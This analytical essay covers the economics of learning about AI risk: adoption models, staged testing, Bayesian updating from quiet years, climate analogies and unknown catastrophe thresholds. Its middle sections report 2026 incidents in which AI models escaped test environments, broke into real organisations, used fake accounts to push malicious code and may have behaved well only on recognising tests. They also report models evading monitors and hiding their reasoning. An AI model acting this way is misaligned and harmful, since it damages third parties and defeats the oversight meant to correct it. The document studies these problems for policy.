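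Gans doubts that laboratory tests can reveal many of the harms people worry about. Pre-market testing works for drugs and building materials because they behave much the same outside the laboratory. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how a chatbot answers a student's question, but not how schools, teachers and students will change once everyone has a chatbot. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation and job losses as further examples.

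*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper commentary, recommends "small-scale experiments" and ways to make adoption more reversible. The recommendation on reversibility follows from the model, but the one on small experiments fits it less well. When use is reversible, small experiments provide too little evidence to change a pessimist's mind. When use is permanent, the best trial in the example covers at least two-fifths of the economy. The case for small trials needs a different assumption about how information arrives.

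### How large a test should be

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, supply such an assumption. They study beta testing, in which a developer releases an AI system to a limited group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. If n people take part, the test produces information with probability

(n/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of people needed to guarantee an answer and α is below 1. The first few users therefore contribute the most. If α is one half and κ is the whole population, testing on 1 percent of people has a 10 percent chance of giving an answer, and testing on 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. The answer can also be good news, whereas in Gans's model the only direct signal is an alarm.

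This assumption makes some testing worthwhile even for planners who would never adopt in Gans's model. Suppose that an answer settles the matter completely (in the original model some uncertainty remains). With the same benefit, damage and weight as before, a planner who tests on a share s of the population gets

√s · β(1 − μ)b − s(μd − b).

The best test covers 20 percent of the population at a prior of 0.4 and 5 percent at a prior of 0.5. Gans's planner would use no AI at either prior. Which model is more realistic depends on the type of harm. A flaw that any user might run into, such as dangerous medical advice, should appear in a small test, but political polarisation may not appear until a large part of the country uses the system.

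Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as the case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then approves systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected costs and bans the rest. But this removes the value of learning altogether, which is a stronger assumption than irreversibility. If the test users have to keep the AI but everyone else can still decide later, the best test at a prior of 0.5 still covers about 1.3 percent of the population, down from 5 percent.

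They also ask who should decide. Developers bear little of the harm to others and may sincerely believe that the risk is low. If developers and the regulator had the same beliefs, a tax equal to the damage actually done would lead developers to choose the right test. But a developer who is certain that the AI is harmless expects never to pay the tax and so releases the system to everyone. The regulator could correct for this optimism by taxing expected damage instead, but it would need to know what each developer believes, and developers would exaggerate their worry to lower their taxes.

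A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they want at least as many users as the limit allows, and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. After the test, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this two-stage rule achieves the best possible outcome as judged by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator who is wrong about the danger will set the wrong limit.

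Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced such a restricted release, Project Glasswing, for its Claude Mythos model.

### Tests that did harm

Laboratory tests can still harm the public, as several incidents in 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models in six of those runs had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth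 incident in September.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

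Anthropic learned from these tests about a problem that its usual checks had missed. It writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for the same behaviour. It also paused its cybersecurity tests and, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), resumed them with monitors that block attempts to escape. In terms of Gans's model, the harm was survivable and led to a correction. But stopping the tests did not return the stolen data, so even a test that a company can end at any time may do permanent damage.

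The incidents also show why the amount of use matters. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk independently, 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including a break-in. But a large number of runs is not enough by itself. In Gans's model, the signal arrives by the end of the period in which the AI is used, whereas in practice somebody has to look for it. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

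Even then, people may disagree about what they have learned. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

Follow-up tests in simulation were harder to interpret. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos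 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. If they behave better because they recognise tests, laboratory results would overstate the models' safety in real use, and λ would be lower than it appears.

### Which dangers give a usable warning

Gans's argument for early use works best for harms that start small, appear soon and grow with the number of users, as fraud and faulty advice seem to do. It works less well for slower harms. Concern about social media's harm to children's mental health, which Gans mentions in the commentary, became widespread only after the platforms were everywhere and hard to withdraw, for example. If a full period of use reveals a real harm only half the time, the cutoff for reversible adoption falls from 0.39 to 0.30,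 close to the 0.25 that applies with no learning.

The case for adopting early in order to learn does not apply to extinction that comes without warning. Gans sets the value of society without AI at zero, so the damage from extinction has to include the loss of everything else people value. More importantly, nobody would survive to act on the bad signal, so the only plan anyone could carry out is the one for when no bad signal arrives. That plan is a fixed timetable, which the planner could set on the first day. Learning is therefore not a reason to start early, though using the AI may still be worthwhile if the danger is unlikely enough.

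Many fatal dangers might announce themselves through smaller accidents first. Suppose that full use of a dangerous AI causes a survivable accident with probability w, after which society withdraws it for good, and otherwise kills everyone. Let the accident cost 4, as before, and extinction 1,000. The highest prior at which full use is worthwhile is then

(1 + β)b / (4w + 1000(1 − w) + βb).

| Chance that a survivable accident comes first | Highest acceptable prior |
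|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 12.8% |
| 100% | 38.8% |

Even if a warning came 99 times out of 100, the remaining chance of extinction would lower the acceptable prior by about two-thirds. The break-ins of 2026 were survivable accidents of this kind, and they exposed recklessness that could matter more in a more capable system. But we can't infer from them how often a dangerous system would cause a small accident before a fatal one, and the result of this calculation depends almost entirely on that frequency.

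## How fast the probability of catastrophe can be learned

How long a society should wait for evidence depends on how much the evidence is likely to change its beliefs. If hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year are equally likely, Jones's planner would wait up to 114 years for a perfect answer, and up to 39 years for the ambiguous safety test that doubles the odds of one hazard or the other. By the same calculation, the planner would wait at most about five years for a test that could move the probability only from 50 percent to 55 or 45. Survival is even weaker evidence, since it takes 20 years without a catastrophe to raise the planner's belief in the lower hazard from 50 to 55 percent.

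### Counting quiet years

Suppose a danger has a constant but unknown hazard rate δ. The chance of t quiet years is then e^(−δt). Statisticians often describe beliefs about such a rate with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

δ^(a−1) · e^(−bδ),

and whose mean is a/b. To update it after t quiet years, the planner multiplies the density by e^(−δt). This only changes b into b + t, so the result is another gamma distribution, and the expected hazard is now

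a / (b + t).

The prior works like an earlier record of *a* catastrophes in *b* years. Each year without a catastrophe lengthens the record, and *b* such years halve the expected hazard. Three planners who all start with an expected hazard of 1.5 percent can therefore learn at very different speeds if their values of *b* differ.

| Prior | Expected hazard now | After 10 quiet years | After 50 quiet years |
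|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 6.7 | 1.5% | 0.60% | 0.18% |
| a = 1, b = 67 | 1.5% | 1.30% | 0.86% |
| a = 10, b = 667 | 1.5% | 1.48% | 1.40% |

The planner in the first row thinks the hazard is probably close to zero but might be very high, and a few quiet years make those high values implausible. The planner in the last row is fairly sure that the hazard is near 1.5 percent, so 50 quiet years hardly change the estimate.

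A planner may also want to be confident that the hazard is below some limit. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a quiet record falls to 5 percent after about 300 years. A planner who starts with almost no information (a = 1 and b close to zero) therefore needs about 300 quiet years to be 95 percent sure that the hazard is below 1 percent a year, and about 3,000 to be equally sure that it is below 0.1 percent.

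Over t years without a catastrophe, the odds of a 1 percent annual hazard against a 2 percent one grow by a factor of e^(0.01t), so they double every 69 years. The odds of 1 percent against 20 percent double in less than four years. Survival soon becomes strong evidence that a technology is not extremely dangerous, but it is almost useless for distinguishing a 1 percent hazard from a 2 percent one. Jones's planner would use the technology for 40 years at the lower hazard and not at all at the higher.

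If the danger exists only while the AI is in use, the planner also has to run the risk to collect this evidence. If the higher and lower hazards start out equally likely, ten years of use carry a 14 percent chance of extinction. Surviving those years raises the probability of the lower hazard from 50 to 52.5 percent.

### What climate records can teach

Climate economists have studied how fast a planner learns from annual temperature readings. The planner is usually trying to learn the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases. Each reading is weak evidence because random weather obscures the trend.

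In 1999 David Kelly and Charles Kolstad modelled a planner who doesn't know the heat capacity of the ocean, and learning took about 90 years. In *The Climate Change Learning Curve* (2004), Leach assumed two unknowns, the effect of carbon on temperature and the persistence of random shocks. A run of warm years could then mean either that carbon has a strong effect or that one chance warming is fading slowly. Leach found that learning might take thousands of years.

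Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, distinguish between finding the true sensitivity and ruling out the worst values. In their model, this year's warming T depends on last year's:

T = β₁ · T(last year) + β₂ · log₂(M/M₀) + weather.

M is the stock of greenhouse gases, M₀ is its pre-industrial level, and the weather term has a standard deviation of 0.11°C. The planner doesn't know β₁, the share of one year's warming that carries over to the next. A doubling of greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by β₂/(1 − β₁), which becomes very large as β₁ approaches 1. Moderate uncertainty about β₁ therefore leaves a small chance of extreme warming.

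If S is the variance of the planner's belief about β₁ and σ is the standard deviation of the weather, each reading raises 1/S by T²/σ². Readings are therefore more informative when the planet is warmer, so the planner learns partly by letting the harm happen.

Kelly and Tan ran 150 simulations for each of 50 possible true values of climate sensitivity. The simulations started from the scientific estimates of 2005, which had a best estimate of 2.76°C and about a one in six chance of 4.26°C or more. On average, the planner needs only 9 years to reject values at least 1.5°C above the current best estimate with 99 percent confidence, and 15 years to reject them with 99.9 percent confidence. Establishing the true value to within 5 percent takes about 80 years. In a version with a slowly warming ocean, the two shorter times increase to between 16 and 24 years.

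The planner rules out extreme values first because they started with little probability and fit ordinary readings badly. Learning is much slower if the true sensitivity is high. Sensitivities of 2.76°C and 4.26°C correspond to a β₁ of 0.65 and 0.77, which the planner can tell apart fairly soon. Sensitivities of 5°C and 6.5°C correspond to 0.81 and 0.85, which are closer together and so take longer to distinguish. For the highest true values, rejecting still higher ones can take 90 years or more.

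Even this partial learning is enough to change policy. At first, a planner who will never learn more about the sensitivity emits 38 percent less than one who already knows it, as insurance against the worst cases. A planner who expects to learn initially emits only 19 percent less. This fits the earlier finding that expecting to learn can reduce caution when the harm is lost consumption and the curvature of utility is above 1 (here it is 1.5). The smaller cut also depends on warming being slow enough for the planner to change course after bad news.

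The climate planner gets a temperature reading every year from the same process that would cause the disaster. There is no comparable measurement for extinction from AI. A closer parallel is the model in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), where the planner learns from severe climate impacts or from their absence. A carbon price normally tends to rise with income, but with this kind of learning, the price in the model no longer follows income.

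Protection can slow learning too. In *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, Kelly, Heutel and colleagues study a planner who can cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Cooling slows the planner's learning because it brings the temperature change closer to zero, and a smaller change is harder to distinguish from normal variation in the weather. A safeguard for AI could have the same effect if it prevented small accidents without leaving a record of what would have happened.

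### When more evidence makes beliefs worse

All of these calculations assume that one of the planner's hypotheses is true. Bayes's rule only moves probability between those hypotheses. If none of them is true, evidence can make the planner more confident in a wrong answer, which climate researchers call negative learning.

Ozone is a well-known case. In 1976 the US National Research Council estimated that halocarbons, which included the spray-can propellants of the time, would eventually destroy 7.5 percent of stratospheric ozone. A later panel raised the figure to 16.5 percent (Jacobs 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). By 1984 emissions had fallen, new measurements had changed the models, and the projected loss was only 2 to 4 percent. Many governments took this as support for waiting to learn more. Then scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The models had generally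 left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles, so years of better data on other reactions had not made the projections more accurate.

Simulations of climate policy show that a planner's forecasts can get worse with more data, even if the planner applies Bayes's rule correctly. Suppose warming sets off a feedback that the planner's model leaves out. The planner sees more warming than expected and usually settles on a climate sensitivity that is too high. But the missing feedback grows differently from the one in the model, so forecasts of future temperatures are still too low. The planner's 100-year forecasts get worse from 2000 to 2080. The average cost is $1.1 trillion in lost consumption, in 1995 dollars.

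The gamma calculation has the same weakness because it assumes a constant hazard. Suppose that AI is harmless for 30 years and then becomes very dangerous, as might happen if only AI above some level of capability can cause a catastrophe. A planner who starts with a = 1 and an expected hazard of 1.5 percent, and who updates correctly under the model, would lower that estimate to 1.0 percent over those 30 years. The estimate would therefore be at its lowest just before the danger began.

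### The evidence that only survivors see

Every society that studies its own history finds that it has survived, however high the risk of extinction was. Some philosophers and scientists infer from this that historical records make deadly catastrophes look rarer than they are.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model of a single disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and if it does, humans survive with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain humans, the share with an eruption is

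PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, this share is only 9 percent. Estimates of the frequency of eruptions based on the histories of surviving worlds would be too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, and conclude that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for any catastrophe that would leave no observers.

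Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. A simple count supports him. If 1,000 planets face a 1 percent annual risk of extinction and another 1,000 face a 2 percent risk, about 500 of the safer planets will still have people after 69 years, but only about 250 of the others. Survivors who don't know which kind of planet they live on should therefore think the safer kind twice as likely, which matches the ordinary Bayesian calculation. Dangerous worlds leave few survivors to record their disasters, but for the same reason survival is evidence of a safe world, and the two effects cancel.

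The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If they take it as given, a record without extinctions was certain whatever the hazard, so they learn nothing from it. If they count their existence as something that might not have happened, they learn at the slow rates calculated above. The planet count supports the second view, but it assumes that people should reason as if they could have been on any of the surviving planets. Some find this doubtful because nobody could ever have observed the other outcome.

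Physicists faced a practical version of this problem when people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Earth is still here, but nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to solve this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. They argued that if such disasters were frequent, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early, whereas the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that this does not follow from their assumptions. Under a constant hazard, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's age contains no information about the hazard.

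This dispute matters less for AI than it may seem. Even if survival counts as evidence, it takes decades to become informative. The bias, if it exists, disappears for accidents that everyone survives. In the toy model, when Q is 1, the share of surviving histories with an eruption is P.

### Faster evidence about AI

People can also learn about the hazard much faster from accidents they survive than from quiet years. Suppose there are 100 near misses, on average, for every fatal accident. A hazard of 1 percent a year then produces about one near miss a year, and a hazard of 2 percent about two. Starting from equal odds, a decade with ten near misses makes the lower hazard 21 times as likely as the higher one, while a decade with 20 makes the higher hazard 48 times as likely as the lower one. With quiet years alone, it would take about three centuries to move the odds by a factor of 21.

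A planner can estimate the hazard from near misses only if they know the ratio of near misses to fatal accidents, which the break-ins of 2026 did not reveal. If that ratio could be anywhere from 50 to 200, two near misses a year could mean a hazard of anywhere from 1 to 4 percent a year. The planner therefore learns more from a near miss about how a system fails than about the chance that a failure kills everyone.

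Still, a single incident can show how a system fails, and the weakness can sometimes be fixed within months without estimating a hazard rate. After its incident with the fake accounts, which it reported in August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It could resume most testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

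Experiments can be just as quick. One good result on the ambiguous safety test described earlier doubles the odds that the hazard is the lower one, as would 69 years without a catastrophe. Theory can be quicker still, since a convincing argument that a type of system must be safe or unsafe could settle the question without any waiting. But AI developers have no natural record like the collisions in nature that physicists could compare with the collider.

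The greater difficulty is that the hazard changes as the models do. Developers often replace a model within months, and evidence about the old one may not apply to its successor. A simple way to allow for this is to give older evidence less weight. If a quiet year loses half its weight every ten years, even an endless quiet record never counts for more than about 14 years of current evidence, which by itself could never rule out a hazard of 20 percent a year with 95 percent confidence. If evidence loses half its weight in a single year, the record never counts for more than about a year and a half. Evidence from near misses and tests also goes out of date, but it can be useful before then.

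### Would new evidence bring experts together?

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12 percent. The institute asked both groups to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

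If every such question closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take about 14 questions. More may be needed, because several questions about AI capabilities could provide much the same evidence.

The two groups can both be reasonable even though their estimates converge slowly. People who follow Bayes's rule can't expect future evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. Each group therefore expects the evidence to move the other group's estimate towards its own. A sceptic may also accept that AI will soon be very capable but doubt that it would kill everyone, in which case rapid progress would do little to change the sceptic's estimate.

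Some forecasts about progress can already be checked against events. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result gave both groups reason to revise their expectations about capabilities, but it was much weaker evidence about extinction.

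A society that waits for experts to agree may wait far longer than a planner with a single set of beliefs. The planner needs only enough evidence to change one decision, while a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and a worrier who puts it at 20 percent may each need a lot of evidence before they support the same policy.

### Signals that are getting weaker

Many tests of AI rely on monitors, often other AI models, that review what a system does. Monitors may also read the system's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

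Monitorability seems to be getting worse. In May 2026 AISI published a study of how oversight might decline, drawing on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. Its researchers then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

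Developers have found similar trends. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) indirectly measures how easily models can be monitored through their written reasoning, by testing how well they reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

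A weaker monitor makes every clean test less informative. The table shows how a monitor's chance of catching a dangerous model affects what a developer can learn. It assumes that the monitor raises a false alarm over a safe model 5 percent of the time, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing.

| Chance of catching a dangerous model | Effect of one clean test on the odds of safety | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
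|---|---|---|
| 90% | × 9.5 | 2 |
| 50% | × 1.9 | 5 |
| 20% | × 1.2 | 18 |

The last column assumes the tests are independent. A model that has learned to recognise tests may pass all 18 for that reason, and the later passes would then add almost no evidence.

Developers may also fail to notice that the monitor has weakened. If they still believe it catches 90 percent of dangerous models when it really catches 20 percent, two clean tests will make them 99 percent confident that the model is safe, although the evidence supports only 59 percent confidence. This would be negative learning, as happened with ozone, and repeating the same tests would only make the developers more confident.

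## Unknown thresholds and learning by approaching them

The danger of AI may depend less on how long people use it than on how capable it is. Systems below some level of capability might be safe to use for centuries, while a system above it would kill everyone. Economists call such a level a catastrophe threshold. Since the 1970s they have studied unknown thresholds, mostly for natural resources and the climate. The constant hazards in the previous sections are state risk, which accumulates with time spent at a level. Models with an unknown threshold instead involve step risk, which comes from each advance to a new level.

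In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert (2017) compares approaching an unknown threshold to blowing up a balloon. Each safe breath shows that the balloon can hold that much air, but not how close it is to bursting.

### Where to stop

Let F(s) be the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below level s, and let L(s) = 1 − F(s) be the probability that level s is safe. A planner who reaches s and survives can rule out every threshold up to s. By Bayes's rule, all the higher thresholds become more likely by the same factor, 1/L(s). The chance of surviving a further step of size d is therefore

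L(s + d) / L(s).

Suppose that welfare at level s is u(s) and that extinction is worth zero. A planner who intends to stop at level x expects welfare of L(x) · u(x). Going slightly further adds u′(x) if the planner survives, but loses all of u(x) if the threshold is in the way. The gain and the loss balance where

u′(x) / u(x) = f(x) / L(x),

where f is the probability density of the threshold. The left side is the proportional gain in welfare from one more unit of capability. The right side is the hazard of that unit, given that everything below it was safe. Jones's planner follows the same rule with years of use in place of capability, and Jones's constant hazard is the special case in which the right side never changes.

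For example, let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and let welfare at level s be 2 + s. The planner starts at level 0, with welfare of 2. The condition becomes

1/(2 + x) = 1/(10 − x),

so the best plan stops at x = 4. It has a 60 percent chance of survival and an expected welfare of 0.6 × 6, or 3.6. Stopping at 2 or at 6 would give 3.2.

Now suppose the planner has reached level 4 and everyone is still alive. The chance that level 6 is safe has risen from 40 to 67 percent. Going on to 6 is worth two-thirds of 8, or 5.33, while staying at 4 is worth 6 for certain, so the planner recalculates and still stops at 4.

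This happens because surviving to level 4 multiplies the value of every plan that goes further by the same number, 1/L(4). Those plans keep the ranking they had on the first day, so survival alone gives no new reason to go on. The same is true in Gans's model when extinction comes without warning.

The planner might also hope to learn what kind of technology this is. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 10 or somewhere between 0 and 30, with equal odds on the two ranges. The best stopping point is then 6.5. Surviving that far raises the probability of the wider range from 50 to 69 percent, but the planner still stops there, having already taken into account what survival would show when making the original plan.

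Taking smaller steps doesn't improve the chance of survival either. A planner who jumps straight from 0 to 4 survives with probability 0.6. Pausing at 2 gives a 0.8 chance of surviving the first step and then a 0.75 chance of surviving the second, which is still 0.6 overall. Four hundred steps would give the same result, so a speed limit on its own would only postpone the benefits.

### From cakes to reservoirs

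Murray Kemp posed an early version of the problem in 1976, asking how to eat a cake of unknown size. The eater can't put any cake back, so the total eaten only grows, and until the cake runs out, the eater learns only that some is left. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, point out that in such problems nothing learned before the end can change the plan.

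Tsur and Zemel's 1995 journal article is about an aquifer that rain refills. If the water table falls below some unknown level, salt water may flow in and ruin the aquifer for good. This can happen only when the water reaches a new record low, because every level above the old record has already proved safe. They find a range of water levels at which the planner should leave the water table where it is, because letting it rise would add no safety and lowering it would not be worth the risk.

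In one of their examples, a planner who faces no threshold would lower a full aquifer by 1 unit, while a planner who doesn't know where the threshold is would lower it by only 0.59. But if others had already lowered the aquifer by 0.8, the second planner should keep it there. Their 1996 article found the same pattern for greenhouse gas emissions, as Liski and Salanié recount in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026).

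In the example with levels from 0 to 10, every level from 4 upwards belongs to such a range. A society that had gone to 7 and survived would have no reason to return to 4, since 7 is now known to be safe and brings welfare of 9. It would still have been wrong to take a 70 percent chance of extinction to get there. Two societies with the same values and the same original beliefs can therefore be right to settle at very different levels, depending only on the risks their predecessors took and survived.

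Diekert proves that a single owner of a resource should take one step beyond the known safe level or none. Reaching a given level in several steps carries the same total danger as reaching it in one, but delays the benefits. The best step is smaller when the owner starts from a higher safe level, because there is less to gain and more to lose.

Diekert then lets several users share the resource. Each user keeps the immediate gain from taking more, but all of them bear the risk of crossing the threshold. In Diekert's worked example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and no use yet known to be safe, a single owner would raise use to 35 percent of the resource's capacity, while ten users acting separately would raise it to 51 percent. Once they know that about 43 percent is safe, none of them wants to go further as long as the others hold back. Fear of the threshold can thus enforce restraint without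 a treaty. It can also fail to, because a user who expects the others to take everything does best by trying to do the same.

### Warnings and ways back

The case for small steps changes completely if something happens before the threshold that the planner can notice. Suppose that, with probability q, a clear warning appears just below the threshold, and that a planner who advances in small steps sees it and stops there. With probability 1 − q there is no warning, and a planner who reaches the threshold crosses it. The planner has to decide how far to go if no warning appears. With the same numbers as before, expected welfare from a plan to stop at x is

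(1 − x/10)(2 + x) + q · (2x + x²/2)/10.

The new second term is the welfare saved by warnings, and the best stopping point becomes

x = (8 + 2q) / (2 − q).

| Chance that a threshold gives a warning | Where to stop if no warning appears | Chance of extinction | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 30% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 9% | 6.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0% | 7.0 |

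Warnings that come half the time would cut the risk from 40 to 20 percent if the planner still stopped at 4. Instead, the planner goes on to 6 and accepts a risk of 30 percent, giving up half of the reduction in risk for more capability.

The planner gets these gains only by advancing gradually. Suppose the warning is visible only within 1 unit below the threshold. A planner who moves in steps of 1 or less will always see it before crossing. With steps of 2, the planner sees it in time only half the time, and with steps of 4, a quarter of the time. A planner who jumped straight to the final level would almost always miss it.

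Being able to retreat has a similar effect. Suppose a planner who crosses the threshold can always return to the last safe level. A single jump to 4 is then worth 4.4, because a planner who crosses has to return to 0. Small steps towards 4 are worth 5.2, because the planner returns only to a level just below the threshold.

If retreat is certain to work and costs little, though, the planner doesn't have to approach the threshold in small steps. Jumping ahead, falling back and trying a point in between would also find it, but would mean crossing it several times. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant whose damage a manager can reverse at some cost, and its computations suggest that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold more than once. That would be a terrible way to look for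 a threshold that might be fatal. If each retreat had a 10 percent chance of failing, five crossings would carry a 41 percent chance of extinction, while a planner who approached in small steps would cross at most once.

A gradual approach can also be worthwhile when the damage depends on how far the planner overshoots. *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (Rob, 1991) models firms entering a new market of unknown size. If they build ten factories at once and customers want the output of four, six are useless, whereas firms that build one at a time waste one at most. Later entrants learn from the profits of earlier ones, so the market grows in waves. An earlier version, *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market Under Uncertainty*, reports that this growth is slower than it should be. Diekert attributes the delay to each pioneer paying for information that everybody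 can use. When crossing the threshold is fatal, pioneers also put everyone else at risk, which tends to make expansion too fast instead.

The assumption that a small overshoot is as certain to kill everyone as a large one seems too strong for AI. People might be able to contain a system slightly above the threshold but not one far above it, in which case small steps would be safer even without any warning before the threshold.

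Climate economists have estimated how the risk of crossing a threshold that people would survive changes the best policy. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who learns where a climate tipping point might be by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by an increasing amount over time and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In their 2012 working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, it raises the near-term tax by up to 45 percent. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) finds that three possible tipping points that can trigger each other nearly double today's best tax and lower peak warming by about 1°C.

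Diekert gives two reasons why the policymaker in the 2014 article learns over many periods instead of taking one step: an economy can't replace its capital all at once, so warming has to come gradually, and tipping does more damage the further the climate has gone past the threshold. The carbon tax figures can't tell us how cautious to be about extinction, because people in these models survive the tipping point and adapt to it.

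### When the threshold may already be behind

In the models so far, a planner who crosses the threshold finds out at once. Liski and Salanié instead let time pass between society triggering a catastrophe and the catastrophe happening. They describe a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack some time before the ice gives way, but the planner in their model gets no such warning. Greenland's ice sheet may be such a case, because warming could already have passed the point that dooms it without anyone being able to tell.

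They define the legacy of the past as the probability that society has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If a triggered catastrophe arrives at a constant rate a, then t years at the same level without a catastrophe multiply the odds that one is on its way by e^(−at). The odds of a disaster fall in the same way in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

In the earlier example of a jump from 0 to 4, if the average delay is 20 years, the legacy is 40 percent on the first day, 29 percent after ten quiet years, 20 percent after twenty and 8 percent after forty. If the average delay is 100 years, the legacy is still 35 percent after twenty quiet years, because a quiet period is weak evidence when a catastrophe would take a long time to appear.

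The speed of past advances now matters too. If the society had climbed steadily to 4 over 40 years instead of jumping there, its legacy on arrival would be 22 percent, because dangers at the lower levels would have had decades to appear. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study a related case in which passing an unknown tipping point raises the chance of a catastrophe without causing one immediately. In their model too, survival is some evidence that the tipping point is still ahead.

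What the planner should do about a high legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the harm. Liski and Salanié's planner compares the benefit of going slightly further with

a/(a + ρ) · [(1 − π) · h · D + π · D′].

Here ρ is the discount rate, π is the legacy and h is the hazard of the next untested unit. D is the damage a catastrophe would do, and D′ is the extra damage from being one unit higher when it strikes. The first term in the brackets accounts for the risk of triggering a catastrophe, and the second accounts for the risk of making a pending one worse. The fraction in front discounts both terms for the delay.

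A high legacy calls for caution if retreating would help a lot. Liski and Salanié simulate an epidemic that may have set off a collapse of the health system. A planner who cares mainly about saving lives imposes a full lockdown at first, so that fewer people are infected if the collapse comes. As time passes without a collapse, the planner relaxes the lockdown, and infections eventually return to their initial level. The lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher.

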